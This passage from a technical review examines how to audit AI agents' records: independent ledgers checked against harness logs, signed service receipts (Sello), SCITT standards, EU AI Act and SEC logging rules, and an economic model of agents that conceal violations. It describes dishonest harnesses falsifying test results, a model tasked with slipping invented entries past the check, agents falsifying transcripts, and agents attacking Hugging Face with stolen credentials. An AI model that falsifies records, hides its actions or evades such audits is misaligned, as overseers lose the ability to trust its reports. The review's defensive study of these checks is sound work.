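The researchers made the comparison mechanical because readers gained little from having both accounts. The three models that served as readers named the fault no more often with the ledger and the record than with the record alone. Most of what they cited from the ledger was the agent's own words, and a log of the conversation proves only that the agent wrote them. The study did not test whether having both accounts would help readers notice more alterations.

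The second writer is fairly simple, with about 230 lines of code for the mechanism and 15 to 26 more for each record format to split records into units. It delayed each call to the model by about a millisecond. The ledger needs to hold only slightly more data than the record it checks, but in the experiment it took up 2.8 times as much space because some harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step and the program saved each version.

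Other researchers also observe agents from outside. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a system that runs an agent in a small virtual machine and monitors its system calls, which can reveal actions by helper scripts that are missing from the agent's own record. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) tests agents with mock services and collects evidence through channels the agents cannot manipulate. Dai and colleagues trace the idea of having each party keep its own record to 2007 work on distributed computer systems. They add a comparison of the two accounts in both directions and a count of how often an auditor would be right.

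### Tests on records the researchers had not seen

An auditor usually has only one record of a run, with no clean original to compare it with, and needs rules that nobody has adjusted to fit that record. The researchers worked toward these conditions in stages.

| Model driving the agent | Harnesses | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged by the check for inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | All five | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named in advance |
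| GPT-5.5 | aider, mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, later runs | cline, opencode | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the DeepSeek runs, the checks found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewritten items and 38 of 43 inventions. The number of false alarms is less certain, because the researchers exempted some kinds of legitimate text beforehand but added other exemptions after reading these records. Without the later exemptions, the check for inventions would have flagged 37 honest records. Most involved one harmless situation that the researchers had foreseen for one record format but not for two others.

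They removed this doubt in November by publishing the rules and exemptions in their code repository before the first GPT-5.5 run. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the checks found 64 of 66 alterations. Of the 84 unaltered records, the check for inventions flagged none and the check for omissions flagged 15. All 15 came from SWE-agent, which had left out tool calls that the model had made, so the flags were correct. The check missed four other SWE-agent records that also lacked calls.

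A lack of false alarms could mean that a check never flags anything, so the researchers compared each unaltered record with the ledger of a different run, where almost nothing should match. The check for inventions flagged all 199 records they tried.

The later runs with cline and opencode used the same rules. The 52 alterations include five omissions in opencode's records that the planned scoring script missed because it decoded a database export incorrectly. The researchers counted them after fixing the decoding. Without that correction, the total would have been 47 of 56. None of the 140 unaltered records from the GPT-5.5 runs caused a false alarm, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a true false-alarm rate of around 2%.

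The researchers also tested the checks against an informed attacker. They gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add to each of 100 records an invention that the check would miss. It succeeded in 35 of the first 50 attempts, always through the same gap. The researchers then changed one line of the rules, and the repaired check caught all of the next 50 attempts, even though the attacker knew about the repair. The repaired check also flagged 2 of 21 honest cline records, neither of which the original had flagged. A more capable attacker with more time would probably find other gaps.

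All these results come from programming tasks of at most seven minutes, in which the researchers made the alterations themselves and acted as the only operator. Nobody has measured how many false alarms the comparison would raise on a run that lasts days. It might work just as well, but a longer record contains more honest text that could trigger a false alarm.

### A harness that also deceives the model

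In 14 runs, the researchers set up a harness to report a failed test as passed, both to the model and in its record. Comparing the record with the model's messages could not expose the falsehood, because both contained it.

The second writer had independently logged the test's *exit code* in the other half of the ledger. An exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends to indicate whether it succeeded. In 11 of the 14 runs there was a failed test to misreport, and the exit codes exposed the misreport in all 11. They caused no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

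The agent repaired the program in 12 of the 14 runs even though every test result it saw was a pass. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly concluded from the record alone that the fault was still there. With the ledger as well, it wrongly concluded both times that the agent had fixed the fault. Two runs are too few for a general conclusion, but they show that a second account can mislead a reader who doesn't know which parts of it to trust.

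An exit code shows that a program failed but not what it printed, so this half of the ledger is much less detailed than the other half. Some text in a record never passes between the harness and the model, so the comparison has little to check it against. Several of the missed alterations were in such text.

Refunds would be harder to check than tests. A harness might report a $45 refund to the model when the payment company had refunded $450. A log of the processes and files on the host would probably not show the difference, because the refund happens on the payment company's computers.

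The harness must also be unable to bypass the second writer. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers closed every network route from the harness except the one through the second writer, and no outside connection succeeded. They also did not let the harness write entries in the second writer's name. An agent that fixes code can work under these restrictions, but the refund agent has to reach the payment company and the mail provider, so the second writer would have to cover those connections too.

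The study tested dishonest harnesses, but an agent can also make a record false, as METR (2026) found in some transcripts from the July intrusion. A separate log of the processes that actually ran might expose some of the false entries, though Dai and colleagues did not test this.

### The model provider's copy

So far, the experiment assumes an honest operator. Whoever runs the second writer can rewrite the ledger, and in the refund case that would be the support firm. The firm could make the ledger match a false record, and the shop would have two accounts that both came from the firm.

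The model's provider may have its own copies of the calls to the model, which the operator cannot change. For the first 84 runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the checks gave the same results when run on the provider's copies. An auditor with these copies could therefore check the record against the model's messages without trusting the operator's ledger. The copies contain only those messages, so the auditor would still need the operator's log of processes and exit codes.

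The provider doesn't always have a copy. In the later runs with cline and opencode, it returned copies of 426 of the 584 calls. All of these matched the ledger, but the auditor would have no outside evidence for the other 158.

The operator often decides in advance whether a copy will exist. According to OpenAI's *Get chat completion*, a customer can retrieve a chat response later only if the original request asked for it to be stored. The harness sends that request, so a dishonest firm could choose not to ask for storage. The researchers were also retrieving calls from their own runs, whereas the shop cannot access the support firm's account. The shop would need the firm to cooperate or the provider to hand over the firm's data.

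Retention periods are short as well. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Customers it approves for *zero data retention* can have their content left out of these logs, and OpenAI then ignores any request to store a chat response.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep the content of conversations by default, but requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. It may keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. An ordinary refund would be unlikely to trigger a flag, so if the customer complained after two months, Anthropic's copy would probably be gone.

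Both companies are now developing ways to monitor for misuse without holding the data themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which customers' content stays on infrastructure the customers control, while automated checks look for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a similar option that lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts with their own encryption keys.

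Banks and other regulated companies asked for this arrangement because they often cannot let a supplier keep confidential material. Their reasons are good, and the shop's customers would benefit from the privacy too. But if the support firm chose it, the firm would hold the only copy of the conversations, and the provider could no longer contradict the firm's account.

The provider also has to be independent of the operator. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was both provider and operator, so its copy of the models' messages was not outside evidence.

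Even a complete and independent copy covers only what passed between the harness and the model. For the disputed refund, it would show the model's request for $450 and what the harness sent back, but not the request that the payment company received.

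## Sello: receipts signed by the services an agent calls

The payment company has a record of the refund request it received, and the support firm can't edit that record. Sello, a protocol Figuera published in May 2026, has services like this company produce evidence of the calls they receive. The service signs a receipt for each call with a key that neither the agent nor its operator holds. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a transparency log.

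Figuera compares this to Apple's Find My network. A lost AirTag has no internet connection, so passing iPhones report where they detected it, in encrypted messages that only the tag's owner can read. In Sello, the services do the reporting. But Apple can build the reporting into its own phones, whereas each payment company and mail provider would have to decide for itself to issue receipts.

### One refund from token to check

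Sello uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The shop creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The agent's *authorisation token*, a signed digital pass that the agent presents to services, contains the shop's public key and can also list the logs where the shop will look for receipts.

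A $450 refund would then proceed as follows.

1. The agent sends the request to the payment company and presents the token.
2. The company checks the signature on the token, then makes the refund or refuses it.
3. The company writes down what happened and encrypts this text with the shop's public key. It adds an unencrypted header and signs the whole receipt with its own private key.
4. The company sends the receipt to a log, which adds it to a Merkle tree and returns an inclusion proof.
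5. Later, the shop hashes the token and asks each log it trusts for all receipts with that hash in the header.
6. For each receipt, the shop checks that the header gives the address of the log that returned it, and that the inclusion proof leads to a root cosigned by witnesses. It then looks up the company's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the text.

Slightly simplified, the receipt is

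receipt = Sign(company's private key, header ‖ Encrypt(shop's public key, text))

The shop rejects a receipt that fails any of these checks. The support firm can submit anything to the log, but it can't forge the payment company's signature.

Step 3 requires the company to know which key belongs to the shop. A company that deals with thousands of agents has no directory of their owners. It also can't rely on the agent to supply the key with each call, because a hijacked agent could supply the wrong one and the shop couldn't read the receipt. Sello puts the key inside the token, where the issuer's signature covers it. If anyone replaces the key, the signature no longer matches and the company rejects the token. Figuera found no earlier token format with this feature. The closest, DPoP, ties a token to a signing key so the holder can prove the token is theirs.

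The shop still has to trust the token issuer, who can put any key in a token. If the support firm issued the tokens, it could direct the receipts to itself. The shop also can't find receipts for tokens it doesn't know about. In the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents used credentials stolen from Hugging Face. Those credentials would not have contained a key belonging to OpenAI, so receipts from Hugging Face would not have alerted OpenAI to the attack.

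### What the receipt contains

| Field | Content for the refund | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | An identifier derived from the token | The shop |
| Action | The type of call | The shop |
| Request | A hash of what the company received | The shop |
| Reply | A hash of what the company sent back | The shop |
| Result | Success, error or denied | The shop |
| Time | The time on the company's clock | The shop |
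| Optional fields | Anything the company adds, such as the amount | The shop |
| Signing key | An identifier of the company's key | Anyone |
| Token | A hash of the token | Anyone |
| Log | The address of the log | Anyone |

The receipt holds only a hash of the request, so the shop can't read the refund amount from it unless the company has included the amount in an optional field. But the shop can use the hash to check the support firm's log. If the log shows a request for $45, the shop hashes that request and compares the result with the hash in the receipt. If the two differ, the logged request is not the one the company received. In the experiment with a second writer, neither the log on the host nor the model provider's copy could have provided this check for a refund.

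The comparison works only if both sides put the request into the same standard form before hashing it. A mismatch doesn't reveal the right amount, so the shop would have to ask the company for it.

### Why the log's clock decides

Suppose a thief copies the payment company's signing key on 3 June. The company finds out a week later and has the key revoked as of 10 June. Under Sello's rule, the shop rejects any receipt signed with that key if the log added it at or after the time of revocation.

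| Receipt | Date in the receipt | Date the log added it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, from before the theft | 20 May | 20 May | Accepted |
| Forged before the revocation | 7 June | 7 June | Accepted |
| Forged after the revocation, with an old date | 20 May | 12 June | Rejected |
| Genuine, but slow to reach the log | 9 June | 10 June | Rejected |

Whoever signs a receipt chooses the date in it, so a rule based on that date would accept the forgery from 12 June. The rule instead uses the time when the log adds the entry, which the thief cannot choose. The rule also keeps old receipts valid when a company revokes a key as part of a routine change.

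Figuera acknowledges the weakness in the second row. Forgeries that enter the log between the theft and the revocation still pass, which makes the protection weaker than forward integrity. The fourth row shows a drawback of the same rule, which could arise in practice because Sello allows services to submit receipts some time after the call.

The shop now depends on the log's clock instead of the company's. Witnesses limit how far a dishonest keeper could backdate an entry, because an entry supposedly added in May would have to be in the tree heads the witnesses cosigned at the end of May.

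The shop also depends on the registry of keys. In the current version, the registry is a single file signed by one organisation, which could assign a false key to the payment company. Owners may use a saved copy for up to 24 hours, so they can learn of a revocation a day late. Figuera calls the file a stopgap and expects a later version to use an identity system like Sigstore's.

### Costs

A receipt is 467 bytes, however long the request was, because it contains only hashes of the request and the reply. The text is 234 bytes, encryption adds 48, the header adds 112, and most of the rest is the signature.

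Figuera measured the processing time on a laptop in ten runs of 1,000 receipts each. The median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to verify one. In a typical run, 99% of receipts took no more than about 1.5 milliseconds to create. A payment company that handled 1,000 calls per second would use a little under half of one processor core to create receipts, and a shop could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

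These figures exclude network delay because the test used a mock log inside the same program. Figuera did not measure how long a real log takes to accept a receipt. The agent need not wait for the log, because the service can answer the call first and submit the receipt in the background. But the company's service may then crash after making a refund and before the receipt reaches the log. New certificate logs avoid this problem by adding the entry before they sign anything.

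### Who signs in other schemes

Figuera compared Sello with seven other projects that produce signed receipts for agents' actions. Most of them leave the signing key with the agent or its operator. For example, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines receipts for decisions to allow or refuse a tool call. In its reference program, a proxy between the agent and the tool signs the receipts on behalf of whoever runs the proxy.

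*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), a more recent draft from August, has the same arrangement. The key is held by an "enforcement point", a program that runs next to the agent.

| Scheme | Who signs | Use of a transparency log |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The platform that runs the agent | No |
| Agent Passport System | The agent | No |
| Pipelock | A separate program that the operator runs beside the agent | No |
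| Farley's draft, as surveyed in May | Whoever runs the proxy | No |
| AgentROA | The operator's gateway for outgoing calls | Yes |
| Attested Intelligence | A proxy under the operator's control | Partial: linked receipts, but no public log |
| Signet | The tool's server, which signs its responses | No |
| Agent Action Receipts (Sahu) | An enforcement point beside the agent | Optional |
| Sello | The service that receives the call | Yes |

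Signet is closer to Sello than Figuera's scores suggest. Figuera marks it as lacking signatures by the receiver, but also describes the tool's server signing its responses with its own key. According to the description of Sello's software reproduced in Pkg Stats' *sello*, Signet co-signs responses but leaves the receipts in storage that the operator controls. Signet also has no public log, and its encryption key comes from the signer's identity rather than from a separate key held by the owner. Sello's claim to be new is therefore stronger for its combination of features than for signing by the receiver alone.

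A tool's server may not be independent either. If the support firm runs the server that reads orders, the firm itself signs that server's receipts under both Sello and Signet.

Sahu acknowledges that the format can't reveal truncation, unrecorded actions, or entries invented by whoever controls the signer. Sahu accepts these limits because the format is meant for settings where no outside log may be reachable, including on machines without a network connection. A verifier needs only the receipts and a trusted copy of the signer's public key.

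Commercial software for macOS already uses the format. An operator can adopt such a scheme alone, but Sello needs the cooperation of every service whose calls the owner wants to check.

### Actions without a receipt

Only two of the five actions in the refund case involve an outside service that the agent calls.

| Action | Who could sign a receipt |
|---|---|
| Read order 1182 | The shop, if the orders are on its own system; otherwise only the support firm |
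| Read the refund policy | The same |
| Ask the manager for approval | Nobody outside the firm, unless a separate authorisation server handles approvals |
| Refund $450 | The payment company |
| Email the customer | The mail provider |

These two are probably the most important, because they move money and send data out of the firm. But an auditor would still depend on the firm's log to know whether the agent read the policy or asked the manager.

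An owner who finds no receipt can't tell whether the agent made no call or called a service that doesn't issue receipts. The service may also have failed to submit the receipt, or the log may not have returned it. Figuera calls it a *suppression attack* when an agent avoids services that issue receipts, and regards this as the protocol's most fundamental limit.

As a possible remedy, certain services could sign a "heartbeat" receipt every few seconds, whether or not the agent calls them. A gap would then suggest that someone was blocking receipts. Figuera has only sketched this idea, and concedes that the operator might block the heartbeats too. Heartbeats from the payment company would also not show whether the agent had sent a refund through another company.

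Receipts are more informative when the shop compares them with the firm's own log. If the payment company signed a receipt for a refund that is missing from the log, the log is incomplete. If the log contains a refund without a receipt, either the entry is false or something went wrong with the receipt. Dai and colleagues compare two accounts in the same way, but there the operator could rewrite both. Figuera suggests comparing receipts with the log as a future extension but has not built it.

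### Services that collude

If the payment company agrees with the support firm to report a refund that never happened, its receipt will pass every check.

Figuera answers that real events often involve several services. A genuine booking might leave receipts from an airline, a bank and a calendar, so a lone receipt is suspicious when others should exist. This check is useful but not conclusive, and it works poorly for the refund. The mail provider can confirm that the agent emailed the customer about $450, but not that the payment was made. The assumption that at least one service is honest is therefore only partly reassuring, because an honest service can confirm only the calls it received. The customer knows whether the money arrived, and so may be a better source here than any other service.

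A service could also sign several receipts for one event. Sello merges receipts if they have the same signing key, token, type of action, request and reply, and their times match to the second. This removes accidental copies, but an owner who suspects the service of deliberately duplicating receipts would need other evidence.

### What outsiders can learn

Encryption solves much of the privacy problem that prevents a shop from publishing its refund log, because neither the public nor the log's keeper can read customers' names and complaints. But the headers are still readable, and all receipts for one token contain the same hash, so an observer can see which services an agent used, how often and roughly when.

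Anyone who has the token, including the support firm and every service the agent called, can find its receipts by hashing it and searching the log. The mail provider could count the shop's refunds, for example, but not read the receipts. Figuera requires tokens to contain at least 128 random bits so that nobody else can guess one and search for it. A later version might also hide the shop's searches from the log's keeper, but this would add considerable overhead.

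Encryption also limits who can notice a problem, because only the shop can read its receipts. If the shop loses its private key, nobody can read the old receipts. Figuera suggests that services could also encrypt each receipt to a regulator, who could then read it without the shop's help.

### Ten receipts out of twenty

Suppose the agent issued twenty refunds in a week and the payment company published a receipt for each. The shop searches the log and gets only ten receipts, each with a valid signature and an inclusion proof that leads to the cosigned root. The shop has strong evidence for those ten refunds but no indication that there were ten more.

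Each inclusion proof covers only one receipt, so it can't show whether the log returned every receipt that matched the search. Figuera uses this example to separate the validity of each receipt from the completeness of the set, and names three ways receipts can go missing. The log's keeper may withhold them. The search index, which is separate from the Merkle tree, may not list them. Or the shop may have searched the wrong log. The indexing problem already affects Rekor, the Sigstore log that Sello uses as its reference, because Rekor's index doesn't cover arbitrary header fields such as Sello's token hash.

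Figuera describes three ways to seek completeness.

- **Signed answers.** The keeper signs a statement that its answer contains every match in a log of a given size. This does not reveal the ten missing receipts, but if one of them turns up later, the keeper's signature is evidence against it.
- **A full search.** The shop downloads the whole log and searches it. The keeper can't leave out an entry without producing the wrong root. The shop doesn't have to decrypt other owners' receipts, because the token hashes are readable, but 100 million receipts would come to about 47 gigabytes.
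- **Several logs.** The payment company submits each receipt to several independent logs, and the shop searches them all. To hide a receipt, every one of those keepers would have to withhold it. The company would have to sign a separate copy for each log, since the signed header contains the log's address.

The first version of Sello includes none of these. Its tool for searching Rekor comes with a warning that it does not prove it has found every receipt. Even a complete search would cover only receipts that services had submitted, so it would miss a refund if the payment company never issued a receipt for it.

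### SCITT and the standards for signed statements

For signed answers, Figuera draws on the work of the IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). The group has extended Certificate Transparency's approach from certificates to signed statements of any kind, mainly for software. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, sets out the general design, which the IETF published as a proposed standard in June 2026.

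SCITT uses the word "receipt" differently. An *issuer* signs a statement and sends it to a *transparency service*, which checks it against published rules, adds it to a log and returns a *receipt*, a signed proof that the log contains the statement. A Sello receipt is therefore a *signed statement* in SCITT's terms, and a SCITT receipt is like the proof that Sello's log returns. SCITT allows encrypted statements, so Sello's receipts would fit its design.

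SCITT has some of the same limits. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. Issuers can make false statements, or register some statements and withhold others. The standard does not specify how to handle statements signed with a compromised key, a problem that Sello's rule about the log's clock addresses.

The signed answers are not yet available. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) specifies how programs communicate with a transparency service. In the June version, which was awaiting publication as a standard in August, a program can fetch the service's public keys, register a statement, and retrieve the proof for an entry whose identifier it already knows. It cannot search the entries or request a complete list. The payment company could use this interface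 to confirm that the log had registered all twenty of its receipts, but the shop could not use it to find the ten it was missing.

Several people have proposed ways to use SCITT for agents, but the working group has not adopted these proposals. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the operator sign the records and an independent custodian keep the log. That would prevent the support firm from changing an entry later, but not from recording $45 in the first place. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) combines a hash chain with optional registration in an outside log. A third draft, on the IETF's website, covers both the actions an agent took and those that were blocked.

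These formats do not yet work together smoothly. According to slides for the group's meeting on 24 July, published by the IETF (2026), seven independent parties had tested whether their systems could verify one another's records. The tests succeeded in several cases, but each party had devised its own rules for turning a record into bytes and deriving an identifier from them. Two programs that write the same refund differently will compute different hashes. Steven Mih, who reported on the tests, proposed that the group adopt one set of rules for all records and leave their contents to others. A separate group for auditing agents was under discussion but did not yet exist, and the SCITT group's own future was on the agenda.

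### Adoption

In May 2026, Figuera wrote that no service issued Sello receipts or had a reason to start. Since then, no service appears to have announced that it issues them, and the protocol seems to have attracted little outside criticism, perhaps because few people use it.

Sello's software is unfinished. Developers can add receipts to a tool with a few lines of code and try them with a log on their own computer. The software cannot yet check proofs from the live Rekor log or manage services' identities in production, according to its description on Pkg Stats. Version 0.1.13 of the Python package, dated 16 June, lets a service issue receipts, but the owner needs other software to read them.

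Figuera sees three possible incentives. A regulator could require receipts. Payment systems for agents could settle only transactions that have receipts. Services that issue receipts could also earn more trust and charge higher prices, if customers care enough to pay them. The payment route seems the most promising for refunds, because a payment system can enforce the rule on everyone who uses it, much as Chrome enforces the logging of certificates. It would help less with the email in the refund case, because sending an email involves no payment.

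A service also has a reason not to sign receipts, because they can be used against it in a dispute. The payment company may prefer to give the shop an ordinary statement of its transactions. If the shop has its own account with the company and trusts the company, that statement could be enough to settle whether the refund was $450 or $45.

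## The EU AI Act's logging duty, and what audits can deter

A legal requirement is one incentive that might lead services to sign receipts. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, imposes a duty to keep logs, but an operator can meet it with logs it writes and stores itself.

The duty covers only *high-risk* systems. Annex I of the Act concerns AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, border control and recruitment. The refund agent fits neither annex, so these rules would probably not require anyone to log its actions. But suppose the shop also uses an agent to sort job applications. The support firm built this agent, sells it under its own name and runs it on its server. In the Act's terms, the firm is the *provider* and the shop, which uses the system under its own authority,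 is the *deployer*. (The Act calls both of them "operators". Here the word still means the party that runs the agent, which is the firm.)

### Logs for at least six months

High-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help the provider monitor the system after selling it and the deployer monitor it in use. These purposes do not include settling a dispute with a rejected applicant, though the same log might help with that.

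The Act specifies the contents of the log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. That log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for the hiring agent, so the firm has to work out which events are relevant and might not record whether a person reviewed a rejection. As Nian and colleagues showed, an auditor then can't determine whether the firm followed a rule requiring that review.

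*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors fall short of the Act's requirements when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. It proposes a minimum record of interactions between people and AI systems. The argument is somewhat persuasive for the hiring agent, but it is one interpretation of a duty that does not yet apply.

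activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets out the provider's duty to keep logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's in almost the same words. Each must keep the automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The hiring agent's logs are on the firm's server, so the firm must keep them, and the shop may have none to keep. If the two have a dispute, the shop has to ask the firm for the evidence.

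Six months is also short for a dispute. An applicant who is rejected in January and first suspects discrimination in September may find that the firm has lawfully deleted the log. The Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation much longer, for ten years.

### When the operator is the suspect

None of the three articles requires logs to be hash-chained, signed or held by an outside party. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour, but the firm is not an unauthorised third party on its own server. An ordinary text file that the firm can edit could therefore satisfy the wording of the logging duty if it recorded the relevant events.

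The Act relies on inspections and penalties instead. A provider must give a national authority access to its logs on a reasoned request. After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule does not mention the logs.

Amendments in July 2026 gave stronger powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising AI. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows AI Office officials to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal books or records during an inspection. The Office can order a company to retain all data the Office considers necessary. It can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that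 refuses an inspection.

These powers mainly cover systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. If the support firm built its hiring agent on another company's model, a national authority would usually be responsible. Unlike METR, an authority with such powers would not have needed OpenAI's invitation. But the Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market, so it might not have covered the July evaluations.

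Inspectors can seize only records that still exist. A retention order protects the log from the day of the order, and a copy shows what the log contained on the day of the inspection. If the firm rewrote an entry two months earlier and nobody outside the firm holds a hash of the log from before the change, the order and the copy may both preserve the false version. The threat of a fine for misleading evidence deters the firm only if somebody could show that the evidence is misleading. For the hiring agent, inspectors might compare the log with emails to applicants or with the model provider's copies, if those still exist.

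The AI Office can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, but the logs that would prove it may be gone after six months.

### New dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. It left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged.

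Many systems will have longer to comply, because the duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals (the explanatory part) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the first unit sold determines the date for all later units of the same type and model. If the firm sells its first hiring agent in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design for years without the logging duty. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies often replace the model inside an agent, which could trigger the duties if authorities regard it as a significant change.

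The amendments also let the Commission limit the logging duty in Articles 12 and 19, along with other articles, for products where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. For machinery, it must write corresponding requirements, including those of Article 19, into the separate machinery law.

Legislators gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing *harmonised standards*. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the draft stage by 2025, but in July 2026 the recitals still described the standards as delayed. The Commission also has to publish guidelines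 on Articles 8 to 15 and 26. The harmonised standards or the guidelines could recommend hash chains or outside custody. The Agent Audit Trail draft offers a format in the meantime, but it has no legal status.

### A rule for stockbrokers

Some older rules constrain the record keeper more tightly. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs the records of *broker-dealers*, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves. A broker-dealer can store electronic records on a medium that nobody can rewrite or erase, as Schneier and Kelsey recommended to prevent deletion. Since a 2022 amendment, it can instead use a system that logs every change and deletion with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, and that can recreate the original.

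The firm must also name a senior executive or an outside company that commits to giving regulators access to the records, even if the firm fails to produce them.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | SEC Rule 17a-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum retention | Six months | Three or six years for most records |
| Changes to a record | No specific rule | Impossible, or logged so that the original can be recreated |
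| Access if the firm does not cooperate | Inspections and fines | A named executive or outside company must also provide access |

If a similar rule covered the hiring agent, the firm could not lawfully overwrite a rejection without leaving a trace. A dishonest firm might still break that rule, especially if it runs the storage system and the named person is one of its own executives. Until 2022 the existing rule required an outside company for electronic records, which gave regulators a more independent source.

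The rule also can't preserve messages that never reach the archive. In September 2022, sixteen Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion in penalties because their staff had discussed business in private text messages that the firms did not keep. This is the same completeness problem that Zhao's mail gateway exposed. The SEC needed evidence from outside the official archives to find it.

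Private certification may impose similar requirements on agents. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, reportedly requires tamper-evident logs of an agent's actions. This requirement would go beyond the text of the AI Act, and it could apply to the refund agent as well as the hiring agent. But certification is voluntary. A customer who relies on a certificate should also ask who outside the certified firm holds a hash or a copy of the logs.

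### Append-only logs and the right to erasure

An agent's log often contains personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company to erase their data, and forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it. An append-only log is designed to prevent such deletion.

The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions, for example for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The firm could therefore probably refuse to delete an applicant's entry during the six months, but would need another reason to keep it after that.

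In the hash chain from the refund case, deleting the text of entry 3 would leave the auditor unable to recompute h₃. One response is to put a digest of each entry into the chain instead of the entry itself:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(eᵢ))

The firm can then erase e₃ and keep H(e₃), and every link still verifies. Merkle trees already work this way. The auditor can see that there was a third entry but not what it contained. A dishonest firm could use a supposed erasure request to delete an awkward entry, so the auditor would also want a record of who asked for the deletion and when.

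The digest may still be personal data. If an entry has only a few likely texts, someone could hash each of them and see which one matches the digest. Designers can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it, and erasing that value when they erase the text.

Another response is to encrypt each entry with its own key and destroy that key when the entry must be erased. Agent Flight Recorder already gives each entry a separate key. Destroying the key works only if every copy is gone. If the firm can derive the key again from a master key, it has erased nothing. The encrypted text also remains, and somebody might be able to break the encryption decades later.

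The problem is worse when the log is public. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, advises in its 2025 blockchain guidelines against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles. Encrypted or hashed personal data can still fall under the GDPR. Publishing only the top hash of a large batch, as Agent Flight Recorder does, carries much less risk because that hash depends on many entries. Sello's encrypted receipts are harder to erase. The shop can't delete one customer's receipt from the public log, and if it destroyed its private key, it would lose access to all the others too.

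### Gans and Holden's model of audits

Even a log that meets every legal requirement affects conduct only if somebody checks it. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden (2026) ask when random checks deter an agent that can hide what it did. Their theoretical working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, extends earlier models of people who break the law and spend effort to avoid being caught.

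The model has two players. The *provider* sets the agent's training objective, including the penalties for violations, and commits to a lottery that decides how it will evaluate the agent's work. The *agent* then chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much to conceal, for example by presenting a false record. Different types of agent gain different amounts from a violation.

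In simplified notation, a violation is worth

G − k − a·q·S

to the agent, compared with zero for the authorised action. G is the gain from the violation and k is the cost of hiding it. The provider audits with probability a, an audit finds surviving evidence with probability q, and S is the penalty. The agent picks whichever level of concealment gives the highest value, and follows the rules if no level gives more than zero.

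Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and an audit always exposes a violation that the agent hasn't hidden. Hiding a violation costs the agent 40 and reduces the chance of exposure in an audit to 20%. One agent would gain 50 from a violation and another would gain 100.

| Chance of an audit | Agent that would gain 50 | Agent that would gain 100 | Chance of catching the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
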